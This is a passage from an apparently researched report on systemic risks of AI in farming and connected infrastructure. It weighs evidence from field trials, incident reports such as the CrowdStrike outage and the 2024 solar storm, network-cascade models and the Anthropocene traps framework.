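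Advice by phone is much cheaper. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach (2019) pooled trials in which smallholders in Africa and India received farming advice by phone, and estimated that it raised yields by about 4 per cent. The advice did not depend on AI, but the results show that small farmers can gain from digital advice without buying machinery. In 2025 the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts, based partly on AI weather models, to about 38 million farmers.

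That programme could do a lot of good, but it also means that a very large number of people rely on one forecast. An earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana suggests how they might respond. Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave some farmers a forecast, produced without machine learning, of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who got a worse forecast than they expected planted less land, and those who got a better one spent more on seed and fertiliser. If pessimists and optimists both move towards the same forecast, their decisions probably become more alike. The trial was not designed to measure how much a wrong forecast would then harm a region.

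### A production system that was simple before AI

*Anatomy and resilience of the global production ecosystem*, a 2019 review in *Nature* by Magnus Nyström and colleagues, describes the setting these tools are entering. It treats the world's cropland, plantations, pastures and fish farms as one connected system that people have simplified to produce food, fuel and fibre. A Norwegian salmon farm, for example, may depend on soy from Brazil and fishmeal from Peru, so a bad soy harvest or a poor anchovy season can raise its costs.

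Nyström and colleagues identify three features of global farming, forestry and fishing. Producers have become alike because they grow a few profitable species in similar ways. Trade connects them, so a shortage in one country affects buyers in others. Feedbacks have weakened. A village that exhausts its soil goes hungry and has to change how it farms, but a supermarket can buy from another region, and its customers may never learn that anything went wrong. They argue that these features give high and predictable output in the short term but create risks that can spread and interact later.

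The simplification and the trade are well documented. The claim that they make large, connected failures more likely is an inference from theory and past shocks, because there is only one global production system and no other to compare it with. Trade also protects people, because a country with a failed harvest can import food. The review does not measure what AI adds, and it is not an independent check on the Stockholm argument, because Nyström's co-authors include Galaz and Stephen Carpenter, whose models of lakes and fisheries support the case against smoothing.

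Asaf Tzachor and colleagues (2022) addressed that question more directly in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*. They warn that farm data may be unreliable, incompatible between systems or irrelevant to the place where a farmer uses it. Models designed for high yields may recommend so much fertiliser or pesticide that it damages soils and rivers. Many farms may also come to depend on the same platforms, which could fail or be attacked. They suggest testing new systems first in "digital sandboxes", controlled settings in which mistakes do little harm, and involving ecologists and rural anthropologists in the design.

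Tzachor and colleagues base their risk analysis on reasoning and examples, with no new field data. Brian King, one of the co-authors, also worked on the 2021 discussion paper, and the two papers have much in common. The analysis is most useful where it specifies a testable mechanism. For example, a model trained only on yields should recommend more fertiliser than one that also counts nitrogen losses, and researchers could check this by comparing the two models' recommendations for the same fields.

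### From adoption to regime shift

The 2021 discussion paper's boldest prediction is that automation will lead to larger farms and simpler landscapes, and then to regime shifts. Some of these steps have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Status | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Large farms adopt more automation | Observed | Official surveys already show it |
| Automation makes farms larger | Inferred | Land records before and after adoption, with similar farms for comparison |
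| Larger farms make landscapes simpler | Observed as a correlation | Maps of fields and crops as farms merge |
| Simpler landscapes are less resilient | Observed for some functions | Recovery of yields, pests and pollinators after droughts |
| Lost resilience leads to regime shifts | Observed in some ecosystems, inferred for most farmland | Decades of measurements of soil and water |
| AI sets off the whole chain | Untested | All of the above on the same land |

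Automation might make farms larger. If a machine costs €6,000 a year and saves €20 per hectare, it needs at least 300 hectares to cover its cost, so a farmer with 250 has a reason to rent another 50. But a contractor could instead use the machine to serve six neighbours with 50 hectares each. Sharing is already common for ordinary machinery. Income Magazine reports that about 27 per cent of EU farms use a mixture of their own and shared or rented equipment.

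Farms were getting larger long before they used AI. In 1987 half of US cropland was on farms with at least 650 acres of cropland, and by 2012 that threshold had risen to about 1,200 acres, according to James MacDonald and colleagues at USDA. Tractors, bigger combines and herbicides had already allowed one person to work much more land. In Hungary the number of farms fell by 19 per cent between 2020 and 2023 while the total area of farmland barely changed, according to the Hungarian Central Statistical Office's *Integrated Farm Statistics data collection*, which implies that the average farm grew by about 23 per cent. Digital adoption was slowing in those years across the countries that Tur Cardona and colleagues surveyed, including Hungary, which suggests that something else drove most of the change. One possible cause is an ageing farm population.

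Agriculture's share of EU employment also fell, from 5.2 per cent in 2013 to 3.9 per cent in 2023, as The Brussels Times reported in *Decline in EU agricultural jobs highlights sweeping reliance on automation*. The article links the decline to fewer farms, mechanisation and automation, but the figures do not distinguish the effect of AI from that of conventional machinery.

Subsidies make the comparison harder still. Many EU payments depend on the area farmed, so large farms get more money to buy both land and machines. They would then grow and automate at the same time even if neither caused the other. Market concentration has a similar effect. Two companies sell more than half the maize and soybean seed in the United States, and one of them, Bayer, also owns the farm data platform Climate FieldView. If fields managed with the platform come to look alike, the cause may be the seed rather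 than the platform.

There is better evidence that larger farms lead to simpler landscapes. Vincent Ricciardi and colleagues (2021) combined 118 studies from 51 countries and found more crop diversity and more wild species on smaller farms. But automation could also make landscapes more varied. Basso and Antle propose using yield maps to find areas that lose money every year and turning them into strips of prairie or other perennial plants. In an Iowa experiment, Lisa Schulte and colleagues (2017) found 3.5 times as many pollinators and twice as many bird species where they had put prairie strips in crop fields, with much less soil and phosphorus running off. The strips worked without AI, but a yield map shows a farmer where they would cost least. Whether farmers use their maps this way probably depends on whether anyone pays them for the added wildlife and cleaner water.

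Researchers have also measured some of what simple landscapes lose. Delphine Renard and David Tilman (2019) studied 50 years of harvests in 91 countries and found that national output was steadier where farmers grew a greater diversity of crops. Matteo Dainese and colleagues (2019) combined data from 1,475 locations and found that landscape simplification harms pollination and pest control. They attributed up to half of that harm to the loss of species that provide these services. Pollination and pest control are particular functions that a farm can often replace for a time with rented beehives and pesticide.

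Local knowledge is much less well measured. Galaz and colleagues suggest that people may lose practical knowledge of landscapes as those landscapes become simpler, and that this loss could speed up damage to ecosystems. No study seems to have tested what farmers know about their land before and after they start relying on AI. Such a study would be worth doing soon, while there are still many farmers who learned without AI.

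The absence of cases is little evidence for or against the risk of regime shifts, because these shifts can appear long after their cause. Farmland can degrade suddenly, as when Australian farmers cleared deep-rooted trees and salty groundwater rose to the surface, but the salt often took decades to appear. In the model lake, the water stayed clear for about a hundred seasons after the farms had passed the threshold. Camera-guided sprayers have been in commercial use for only a few years, so any shift they contribute to may not have appeared yet.

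## Incident reports: how failures spread through connected systems

People notice within minutes when a computer system fails, whereas damage to soil or water may take decades to show. Companies and regulators often publish what went wrong, and their reports show how a local fault becomes a cascading failure. Four well-documented incidents come from computer security, share trading, meat packing and maize planting. AI caused none of them, so they are only analogies for what might happen when many people depend on the same AI system. An AI-caused failure in food, water or power supply would be stronger evidence.

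### Why small faults can become large ones

The warning about cascades in Galaz and colleagues' 2021 discussion paper draws on Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied accidents in nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous industries. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way people have built the system, though they may still be rare.

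Automated farming could have both features. Galaz and colleagues point out that farms rarely have enough computing power to analyse their own sensor data, so they send it to a cloud service. An irrigation pump may then depend on a mobile network, a distant data centre and a weather forecast, and the farmer may know little about any of them. If the pump acts on the service's advice at once, nobody has time to spot a mistake.

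Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later studied organisations such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which run complicated systems at high speed and have few catastrophes. Perrow's two features therefore help identify where cascades could happen, but not how often.

### A faulty file on 8.5 million computers

The security company CrowdStrike sells software called Falcon, which large organisations use to detect attacks on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file meant to help Falcon recognise a new kind of attack, and Windows computers around the world crashed.

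CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to several mistakes that had been harmless until they combined. The new file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files and the company's tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never tried to read it. The program that checked new files was written as if all 21 would be available, and it approved the file. When Falcon tried to read the missing piece, it read a part of the computer's memory that it should not have, and Windows crashed.

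CrowdStrike released the file without first trying it on a small group of customers. The release came at 04:09 UTC and the correction at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the wide disruption to the kind of organisations that use CrowdStrike. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some ports and factories closed briefly.

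The best measurements are of hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used regular internet scans to see which hospital systems stopped responding. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as medical records and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The scans could not show whether any patients were harmed or whether staff found workarounds.

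CrowdStrike quickly corrected the faulty file, but the correction could not repair computers that had already crashed, so staff had to fix each one by hand. About 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, an example of response diversity.

Falcon includes AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty file contained behavioural rules separate from them. The company has an interest in protecting its AI's reputation, but its account of the missing value is specific and explains the crash without any error by a model.

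### A selling program that ignored the price

A program that was following its users' instructions triggered the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the official investigation, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 index of US shares. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. So when other traders bought and resold contracts faster, the program sold faster too, even if there were no new buyers.

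The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, which spread the fall to the share market. The SEC (the US stock market regulator) and the futures regulator reported that over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from prices moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

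The recovery was also fast. An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Prices were nearly back to their earlier level 36 minutes after the program had started. But the pause covered only the futures market, and some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, partly because investors had placed automatic orders to sell if the price dropped.

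Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. Together with slower middlemen, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Helbing's claim that networks can fail while everyone in charge is doing their best fits this case fairly well, although the market was already turbulent that day and the sale was unusually large. The selling program used a fixed rule with no machine learning. A program that also took price into account might have sold more slowly.

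### One old account and a fifth of the meat

JBS's plants process about one-fifth of the US meat supply, according to a memo by the staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2021). Attackers got into the company's network through an old administrator account with a weak password that nobody had closed (Meat+Poultry, *Oversight Committee releases more details on JBS cyberattack*). On 30 May 2021 they used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and demanded $22.5 million.

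A cyberattack stopped work at JBS plants in North America and Australia, and the company returned to full production on 3 June, according to OCCRP's *JBS Paid $11 Million Ransom to Russian Hackers*. JBS paid $11 million in Bitcoin, although most of its facilities were already running by then, according to Pork Business' *Congress Calls on JBS CEO for Answers on Cyberattack, Ransom Payment*. MeriTalk adds that the company could have restored its systems from its own backups. The attackers claimed to have copied its data, so JBS may have paid mainly to keep the data private.

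The failure reached many plants because they belonged to the same company, and it did not spread from that company to others. AI played no part in the attack, but the case is relevant to AI because, as Galaz and colleagues note, digital farming needs sensors and machines that exchange data in real time, and an attacker can interrupt any of those connections. A four-day stop at one company is a mild version of that risk. If the slaughterhouses had stayed shut for weeks, farmers would have been left with animals they could not sell.

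### A solar storm in planting season

On 10 May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in twenty years reached Earth. It disturbed the upper atmosphere, which distorted the satellite signals that guide tractors. In the central United States, positions were off by up to 70 metres, according to *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, and signals remained unsettled for up to two days.

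The storm came at a bad time because weeks of rain had already delayed planting. Farm Progress reported that farmers had planted 49 per cent of the maize crop by 12 May, compared with 60 per cent a year earlier. US forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the storm but did not realise how much it would affect farmers, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026). During the previous major storm, in 2003, less than 10 per cent of large farm equipment relied on GPS. Many farmers in 2024 thought their own machines had broken until they talked to friends.

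The farms all lost the same satellite signal at the same time, rather than passing the problem from one to another. Farms relying on the same faulty forecast would likewise all make the same mistake. The equipment steered by satellite position and switched seed rows on and off, neither of which requires AI.

The headline billion-dollar figure is a model estimate. In *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) multiplied the estimated loss for a typical farm by the number of farms they thought were vulnerable. Their total ranged from $69.6 million to $1.7 billion, depending on how many farms stopped, how quickly they could plant and how much each delay reduced the harvest. A later presentation on AgManager.info gave about $1 billion as a conservative estimate. Even the highest estimate of the lost harvest, 424 million bushels,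 is less than five bushels per acre of US maize, in a year when the average acre produced about 180. Many farms kept planting through the storm and lost nothing.

### When two networks depend on each other

In the CrowdStrike, JBS and solar storm cases, the trouble spread from one source. Failures could in theory be worse when two systems depend on each other. Power stations, for example, need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this situation in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010.

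The model has two networks, for example power stations and computers. Each station is paired with one computer, and if either fails, so does the other. A station or computer also fails if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. If a few stations break down, their computers stop too. This cuts off some other computers, which then fail and shut down their own stations. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until they die out or nothing works.

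The table applies the model's equations to large random networks in which each station or computer has an average of four links within its own network.

| Stations that break down at the start | Stations still working, network on its own | Stations still working, networks dependent on each other |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

A network on its own shrinks gradually and falls apart only after losing 75 per cent of its stations, while the dependent pair collapses completely at about 38.6 per cent. In general, a single random network holds together if the stations left after the first breakdown have more than one link each on average, while a dependent pair needs an average of about 2.45 links. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), describes the same contrast between gradual and sudden collapse.

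Hubs usually protect a single network against random failures. When two networks depend on each other, hubs become a weakness, because a hub can fail when its partner in the other network has few links and is easily cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a collapse just past the threshold takes many rounds of failures, so operators might be able to stop it if each round took minutes.

The model leaves out batteries, repairs and manual control. A real power station can often run for some time without its control computer. A follow-up, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks in which only some parts depend on the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in the same year that if few enough parts are dependent, the networks fail gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

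### When automation limits the damage

The model also leaves out the reason people connect computers to power grids, which is to control the grids better. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) simulated a power grid in more detail, with a communication network that helped operators respond as failures spread. In all but the most extreme version, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable. Two models of the same kind of system can therefore produce opposite results, depending on whether the connection only spreads failures or also helps operators respond to them.

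There is also some evidence from real grids that automation can contain a fault. Some US utilities have switches that locate a damaged section of line, isolate it and reroute power without waiting for a crew. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that this had reduced the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45 per cent, a figure that describes the best results.

The five-second trading pause in the flash crash may be another example. Prices steadied as soon as it ended, although one event is not enough to show that they would otherwise have kept falling. The pause also used a simple rule. Neither the failures nor the benefits of automatic protection depended on AI, and whether machine learning would improve on such rules is a separate question.

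### Faults that never reach a report

Investigators write reports about failures that did damage, so these reports are little evidence of how often people or machines contained a fault in time. CrowdStrike sent out files of this type several times a day, which implies more than a thousand a year. The company's report explains in detail why one of them crashed computers, but not how many other faulty files the company's checks had caught. Tully and colleagues note that no public health system monitors failures of hospital technology, which is why they had to scan the internet for them.

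Reports also cannot show whether AI makes failures more or less common. Suppose that in one year, serious failures occur at 10 of the 1,000 water plants that use AI to control their pumps, and at 40 of the 10,000 plants that do not. The reports would describe four times as many failures without AI, even though the failure rate was 1 per cent with AI and 0.4 per cent without it. The plants with AI might also be larger or older, so AI might not explain the difference in rates. Regulators would need to know how many plants use AI, what kind of plants they are and how many faults their staff contained. Aviation has collected voluntary reports of near misses since the 1970s. These reports reveal weak points before they cause an accident, but they cannot give a reliable rate because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

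### Separate parts and manual controls

Engineers can limit a cascade by dividing a system into modules, parts that can keep working when others fail. They can also release updates in stages. CrowdStrike now sends new files to a small group first and checks for crashes before sending them further, and it lets customers choose when to receive them. If the first group had been 1 per cent of the 8.5 million affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. But the other 99 per cent would wait longer for protection against an attack that may already be under way.

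If each meat plant had a separate computer network, the company would need more equipment and staff, and managers would find it harder to move work between plants. Isolation can also make failures harder to stop. In Korkali's simulated grid, operators could stop failures through the same connection that could spread them.

A manual fallback lets people carry on when the automated system stops. Farm Progress reported that during the solar storm, farmers had no trouble if they had mechanical row markers, which scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. But farmers had adopted satellite guidance partly because it let them use wider planters without markers. One Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her planting equipment had no manual setting. Griffin and colleagues argue that switching off the guidance no longer returns a farm to its old level of efficiency, because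 farmers have built their work around the guidance. Even farmers who could steer by hand lost the system that stops a planter from sowing the same ground twice, so they wasted seed if they kept planting.

People need practice as well as equipment. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers and make more medical errors when they have to. Regular drills would help, but they take staff away from patients. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals work without their computers for more than 24 days on average after a cyberattack, so a fallback that lasts a single shift is not enough.

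For an individual farmer, a fallback may not be worth the money. MPR News reports an average loss of $17,000 on affected farms in the High Plains. If such a storm comes once every 21 years, that is about $800 a year, and if it only causes losses during six weeks of planting, the expected annual loss falls to roughly $90. Other causes of signal failure, such as deliberate jamming, would raise that figure, but the low expected loss helps explain why experts told MPR News in 2026 that farms had made no widespread upgrades since the storm. A government worried about the whole maize harvest might value a fallback more highly, because many farms would lose their guidance in the same week. The power industry had spent nearly 35 years planning for severe solar storms, and according to Griffin and colleagues the grid handled this one reasonably well.

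## Expert judgement: AI among the Anthropocene traps

Satellite guidance let farmers buy wider planters without row markers, and when the signal failed in May 2024, some had no good way to plant. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evolution of the polycrisis* that whole societies get stuck in a similar way with some of their greatest successes, including automation. A polycrisis is a set of global crises that make one another worse. Their evidence is mostly the judgement of experts, many of whom also devised the categories they were judging.

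### From seabirds to societies

In biology, an animal is in an evolutionary trap when it prefers something that lowers its chances of surviving or reproducing. The preference was usually useful until people changed the animal's surroundings. Seabirds, for example, swallow floating plastic because they can't tell it from the plankton they feed on. People have a similar problem with sugar, which was scarce for most of human history and is now plentiful.

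Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues define an Anthropocene trap as a trap that makes a once useful practice harmful and operates across at least several continents. Unlike a biologist, who can test for a trap by comparing birds that eat plastic with birds that don't, they can't compare the industrial world with one that never used fossil fuels. Societies also don't reproduce as birds do, so the researchers judge the damage by human well-being, which includes access to basics such as sanitation and people's own reports of how satisfied they are.

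A practice must meet three criteria to make the list. It must have begun as a useful adaptation. It must show signs of harming global well-being, or someone must have hypothesised that it will. And it must have a trapping mechanism that, once active, makes the harm harder to escape.

These criteria are better for collecting candidate traps than for rejecting them, mainly because a hypothesis of future harm is enough to qualify. Satellite guidance arguably meets all three, since it helps farmers, a severe solar storm could disrupt it worldwide, and farms have trouble going back to working without it. Most people would still call it a good tool that needs a backup rather than a trap.

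### How a trap closes

The researchers divide the growth of a trap into four phases and illustrate them with antibiotics. In the initiation phase, people find a solution to a problem, as doctors did when they began treating infections with antibiotics. In the scaling phase, use of the solution spreads and people come to depend on it, as hospitals and livestock farms did with a series of new drug classes. In the masking phase, distance and complexity hide the early damage. Resistant bacteria spread between countries while monitoring was poor and most people took antibiotics for granted. In the trapping phase, changing course becomes extremely difficult. Health systems now depend on antibiotics, and some bacteria could become resistant to every drug.

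This is close to Holling and Meffe's account of resource management, in which an industry invests in steady output while a slow variable drifts. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. They add the global scale and ideas from cultural evolution, the study of how people copy, combine and pass on practices.

They name five trapping mechanisms. Constraints arise when a system has lost the variety it needs to adapt, as when farms everywhere use the same methods. Tipping points make a change harder to reverse than to cause, as with phosphorus in the model lake. Conflict keeps countries or companies on a harmful course because each gains from it and they cannot agree to stop together. Permanence means that people rarely lose a technology once they have invented it, and nuclear weapons are the usual example. Scale mismatch separates a decision from its effects, as when a shopper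 never sees the forest cleared to grow a product.

Mathematical models usually represent a trap as a stable state, such as the murky lake, which stays murky after a small disturbance. The researchers suggest that many Anthropocene traps are better described as stable trajectories. Antibiotic resistance never settles, because doctors adopt new drugs and bacteria adapt to them, but the cycle is hard to leave. To show that AI is a trap in this sense, researchers would have to follow users who cut back on it and find out whether they drifted back, and why, since some would return simply because the tool was good. The 2023 paper contains no mathematical model of AI as a trap, and the researchers call their four phases "a simple start".

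### Who drew up the list

The list of traps came from questionnaires, seminars and workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. First, 28 of the Centre's employees named 61 processes that they thought were driving the Anthropocene. Twelve speakers, some from outside the Centre, then gave talks on evolution, because participants' knowledge of the subject varied greatly. Ten people, all later co-authors of the paper, proposed traps in writing. Eight of them sorted the proposals in a half-day workshop, and 14 people attended a second workshop, including some who had proposed nothing and came to scrutinise the proposals. Three authors then assessed each trap using data, published research and their own opinions, which they checked against one another's.

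The second workshop settled both the criteria and the final list, so the criteria were not an independent test of which traps belonged on it. The group was also narrow. Twelve of the 13 authors gave the Stockholm Resilience Centre as an affiliation, and the other worked for a programme at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. None listed a computer science department or an AI laboratory. Simplification is the first trap on the list. Because one co-author, Magnus Nyström, had led the 2019 review of the simplified global production system, the trap's high rating is not independent support for that review.

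| Trap | What goes wrong | Trapping mechanism | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Specialised production becomes vulnerable to shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Growth-for-growth | Institutions pursue growth at the cost of well-being | Constraints, conflict | 4 | Growing |
| Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth past tipping points | Tipping point | 4 | Growing |
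| Division | Global cooperation gives way to conflict | Conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Contagion | Diseases and other shocks spread through global connections | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Infrastructure lock-in | Costly infrastructure outlives its usefulness | Constraints | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Chemical pollution | Long-lasting compounds harm people and ecosystems | Permanence, tipping point | 4 | Mixed |
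| Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
| Technological autonomy | Automated systems stop serving human needs | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
| Misinformation | Falsehoods spread and destabilise democracies | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
| Short-termism | Quick gains win over long-term benefits | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| Overconsumption | Buyers live far from the damage their purchases do | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
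| Biosphere disconnect | City dwellers lose awareness of the ecosystems they need | Scale mismatch | 3–4 | Growing |
| Loss of local social capital | Online contact weakens local ties | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

The scorers placed eight of the 14 traps (57 per cent) firmly in the trapping phase. They gave another four a range of 3–4, meaning they thought those traps might still be in the masking phase. The headline result, that 12 of the 14 traps (86 per cent) could be in an advanced phase, includes those four.

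### Why 45 per cent became 93 per cent

The three scorers also judged how each trap affects every other. The 14 traps give 14 × 13 = 182 effects, because trap A may affect B differently from how B affects A. The five-point scale ran from "dampening" to "amplifying", with "neutral or uncertain" in the middle. According to the abstract, 45 per cent of the effects are reinforcing and 3 per cent are dampening. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a website that explains the framework, gives the amplifying share as 93 per cent.

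The percentages differ mainly because they are shares of different totals. The abstract's percentage is based on all 182 effects, while Globaia's is based only on the 87 that the scorers did not place in the middle of the scale. The paper's main text also contains a small error. It reports 83 amplifying and 6 dampening effects out of 87, but these add up to 89. It gives their shares as 95 and 5 per cent, although 6 out of 87 is 7 per cent.

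| Possible count | Amplifying, share of 182 | Dampening, share of 182 | Amplifying, share of 87 | Dampening, share of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 amplifying, 6 dampening | 45% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| 83 amplifying, 4 dampening | 46% | 2% | 95% | 5% |

The first row fits both the abstract and the website, so the 83 is probably a mistake for 81. *The Anthropocene Strait* (2026), Globaia's animated version of the framework, repeats the paper's 95 and 5 per cent. The error is small, but the choice of denominator can mislead. The scorers saw no clear effect in more than half of the cases, yet a figure of 93 per cent sounds as if nearly every trap worsens nearly every other.

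The experts may have identified few dampening effects partly because of the question they were asked. Everything on the list is there because it does harm, and it is easier to think of ways a war could worsen a pandemic than ways it could slow one, such as by closing borders.

In the study's expert scoring, technological autonomy amplifies eight other traps, as do division, short-termism and overconsumption. The average trap amplifies about six. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that dealing with a couple of traps like these four could relieve several others. But if a second panel disagreed with one score in ten, a trap's count would typically change by about one, so another panel could well have ranked different traps highest. The article doesn't report how often the three scorers agreed before they discussed their differences.

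### Where AI fits

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe technological autonomy as a reliance on automation that can backfire if systems become misaligned with human needs. Automation easily meets the first criterion for a trap, an initial benefit, because it saved people money and work. The second criterion, later harm, is still largely hypothetical. The researchers write that many of AI's impacts are still largely unknown, although others have studied how it amplifies social biases.

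Their indicators for this trap are AI and robotics, and they rate the trend as "growing" because investment was rising and new forms such as generative AI and self-driving cars had appeared. Like the 2021 map of companies, this trend measures adoption, which could rise just as fast if every new system served its users well. An indicator of misalignment might instead measure the share of automated systems in use that pursued a goal their users did not want.

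Permanence is an odd choice of mechanism, because people can abandon a technology without forgetting it. Chemists still know how to make leaded petrol, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. AI will probably not disappear, because developers can copy a model's files at almost no cost, but people could still stop using it. Abandoning a technology is harder when people have lost the alternative. Globaia warns that automation with AI can leave an industry without the skilled people it would need to go back. AI safety researchers have a related worry, which they call gradual disempowerment.

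In the framework's terms, a loss of alternatives is a constraint, the same mechanism that holds simplification in place. People can do much more about constraints than about permanence. For example, a farm can keep a set of row markers, and a hospital can practise working on paper.

Globaia names five of the traps that technological autonomy amplifies: existential technology, division, misinformation, short-termism and the loss of local social capital. It explains briefly that autonomous weapons could add to the technologies capable of ending civilisation, that generative AI makes false content almost free to produce, that recommendation algorithms reward immediate clicks, and that social media feeds compete with time spent with neighbours. On division, its website claims that algorithms designed to hold people's attention "have measurably destabilised politics in several countries", whereas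 the 2023 paper reports only signs of a correlation between social media use and polarisation.

Simplification is not among the five, although the link to it matters most for Galaz and colleagues' argument that automation makes farmland and forests more uniform. The website lists only each trap's strongest links, so the scorers may still have judged this one to be amplifying. The traps the website shows driving simplification are short-termism and overconsumption.

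### Whether the 2023 rating still fits

*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* accepted the paper in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. The scorers placed technological autonomy between scaling and masking. In 2026 Globaia kept that range but marked masking as the current phase and described the trend as growing rapidly. Scaling has continued. Globaia reports that investment in AI rose from roughly $5 billion to $176 billion in a decade, and it now includes AI agents among the systems that make decisions affecting people.

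Whether AI has moved beyond masking depends on what masking means. According to the 2023 paper, signs of many coming failures "may currently be masked", so people can't yet see them. According to the website, people have documented failures such as bias and invented answers, but these rarely change how organisations deploy the systems. Researchers need better measurements if the damage is hidden, but more measurement may not help much if the damage is known and organisations carry on anyway. The claim that damage is hidden is also hard to disprove, because a lack of visible failures is consistent with it.

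The trapping phase has a similar problem. The paper's supplement gives criteria for each trap, and Globaia, which draws on it, describes the final phase for AI as one in which people can no longer switch the systems off. People can switch off almost any system if they accept the consequences, so the phase should be defined by how severe those consequences are, expressed as a number. Researchers could ask a sample of farms to work without a particular tool for a week, then record how much output they lost and how long they took to recover. If one group lost 5 per cent and recovered in two days, while another lost 60 per cent and had still not recovered after a week, the second group would be much closer to a trap, even if both had bought the same software.

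A single rating for all AI and robotics also hides large differences. Only about 7 per cent of EU farms used robots in 2023, which looks like scaling at most. Farmers can ignore a fertiliser recommendation at any time. Satellite guidance may be closer to trapping than either, judging by the 2024 solar storm. The rating of 2–3 is therefore still reasonable for most farm AI, but it may be out of date for work that has moved to generative AI since 2023.

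### A German assessment built on different categories

In the German Informatics Society's December 2025 assessment, funded by the federal research ministry, Schön and colleagues also examine how AI could do lasting environmental damage. They work through three levels, from the conditions under which companies develop AI to the damage, whereas the traps framework follows a practice through time.

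The first level consists of structural conditions, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, limited governance, market pressure and systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The second consists of seven mechanisms that amplify risk, including rebound effects, path dependencies and AI's integration into infrastructure. The third consists of the resulting impacts, including resource depletion, the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge, and weaker social-ecological resilience.

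A rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes an activity cheaper and people do more of it. If software cuts a boat's fuel use per trip by 20 per cent and the owner then makes 30 per cent more trips, total fuel use rises by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). In the German framework, market pressure helps explain the extra trips, and the material harm is the additional fuel burned and fish caught.

The two groups differ on why societies come to depend on AI. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues attribute technology traps to a loop in which people use new technology to solve the problems that older technology caused. For example, a treatment system might hide a lake's warning signs, and people might then use a neural network to find them again. They accept that powerful interests can keep societies on a harmful course, but Schön and colleagues give ownership a much larger role. A lake manager who followed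 Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues might look for a remedy that needs no new technology, such as using less fertiliser. One who followed Schön and colleagues would also ask who profits from selling the treatment system.

The German evidence is no stronger. It comes from a narrative review and six interviews. For the review, the researchers searched between June and August 2025, mainly for work in English, and the first author selected publications by relevance without a systematic protocol. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, with two each on agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They were intended to illustrate the framework, and could hardly have contradicted it because the first author sorted the answers into categories taken from it.

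Schön and colleagues also cite Galaz and colleagues' 2021 work on systemic risk, so the agreement between the German and Swedish researchers is not entirely independent. Schön and colleagues did not score their seven mechanisms, which avoids percentages that look more exact than the evidence behind them, but readers can't tell which mechanism matters most. They say they aim to develop a framework for auditing individual AI systems, alongside proposals for new rules. Auditing a real farm or fishing system would test the framework better than more interviews would.

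### Still waiting for an outside test

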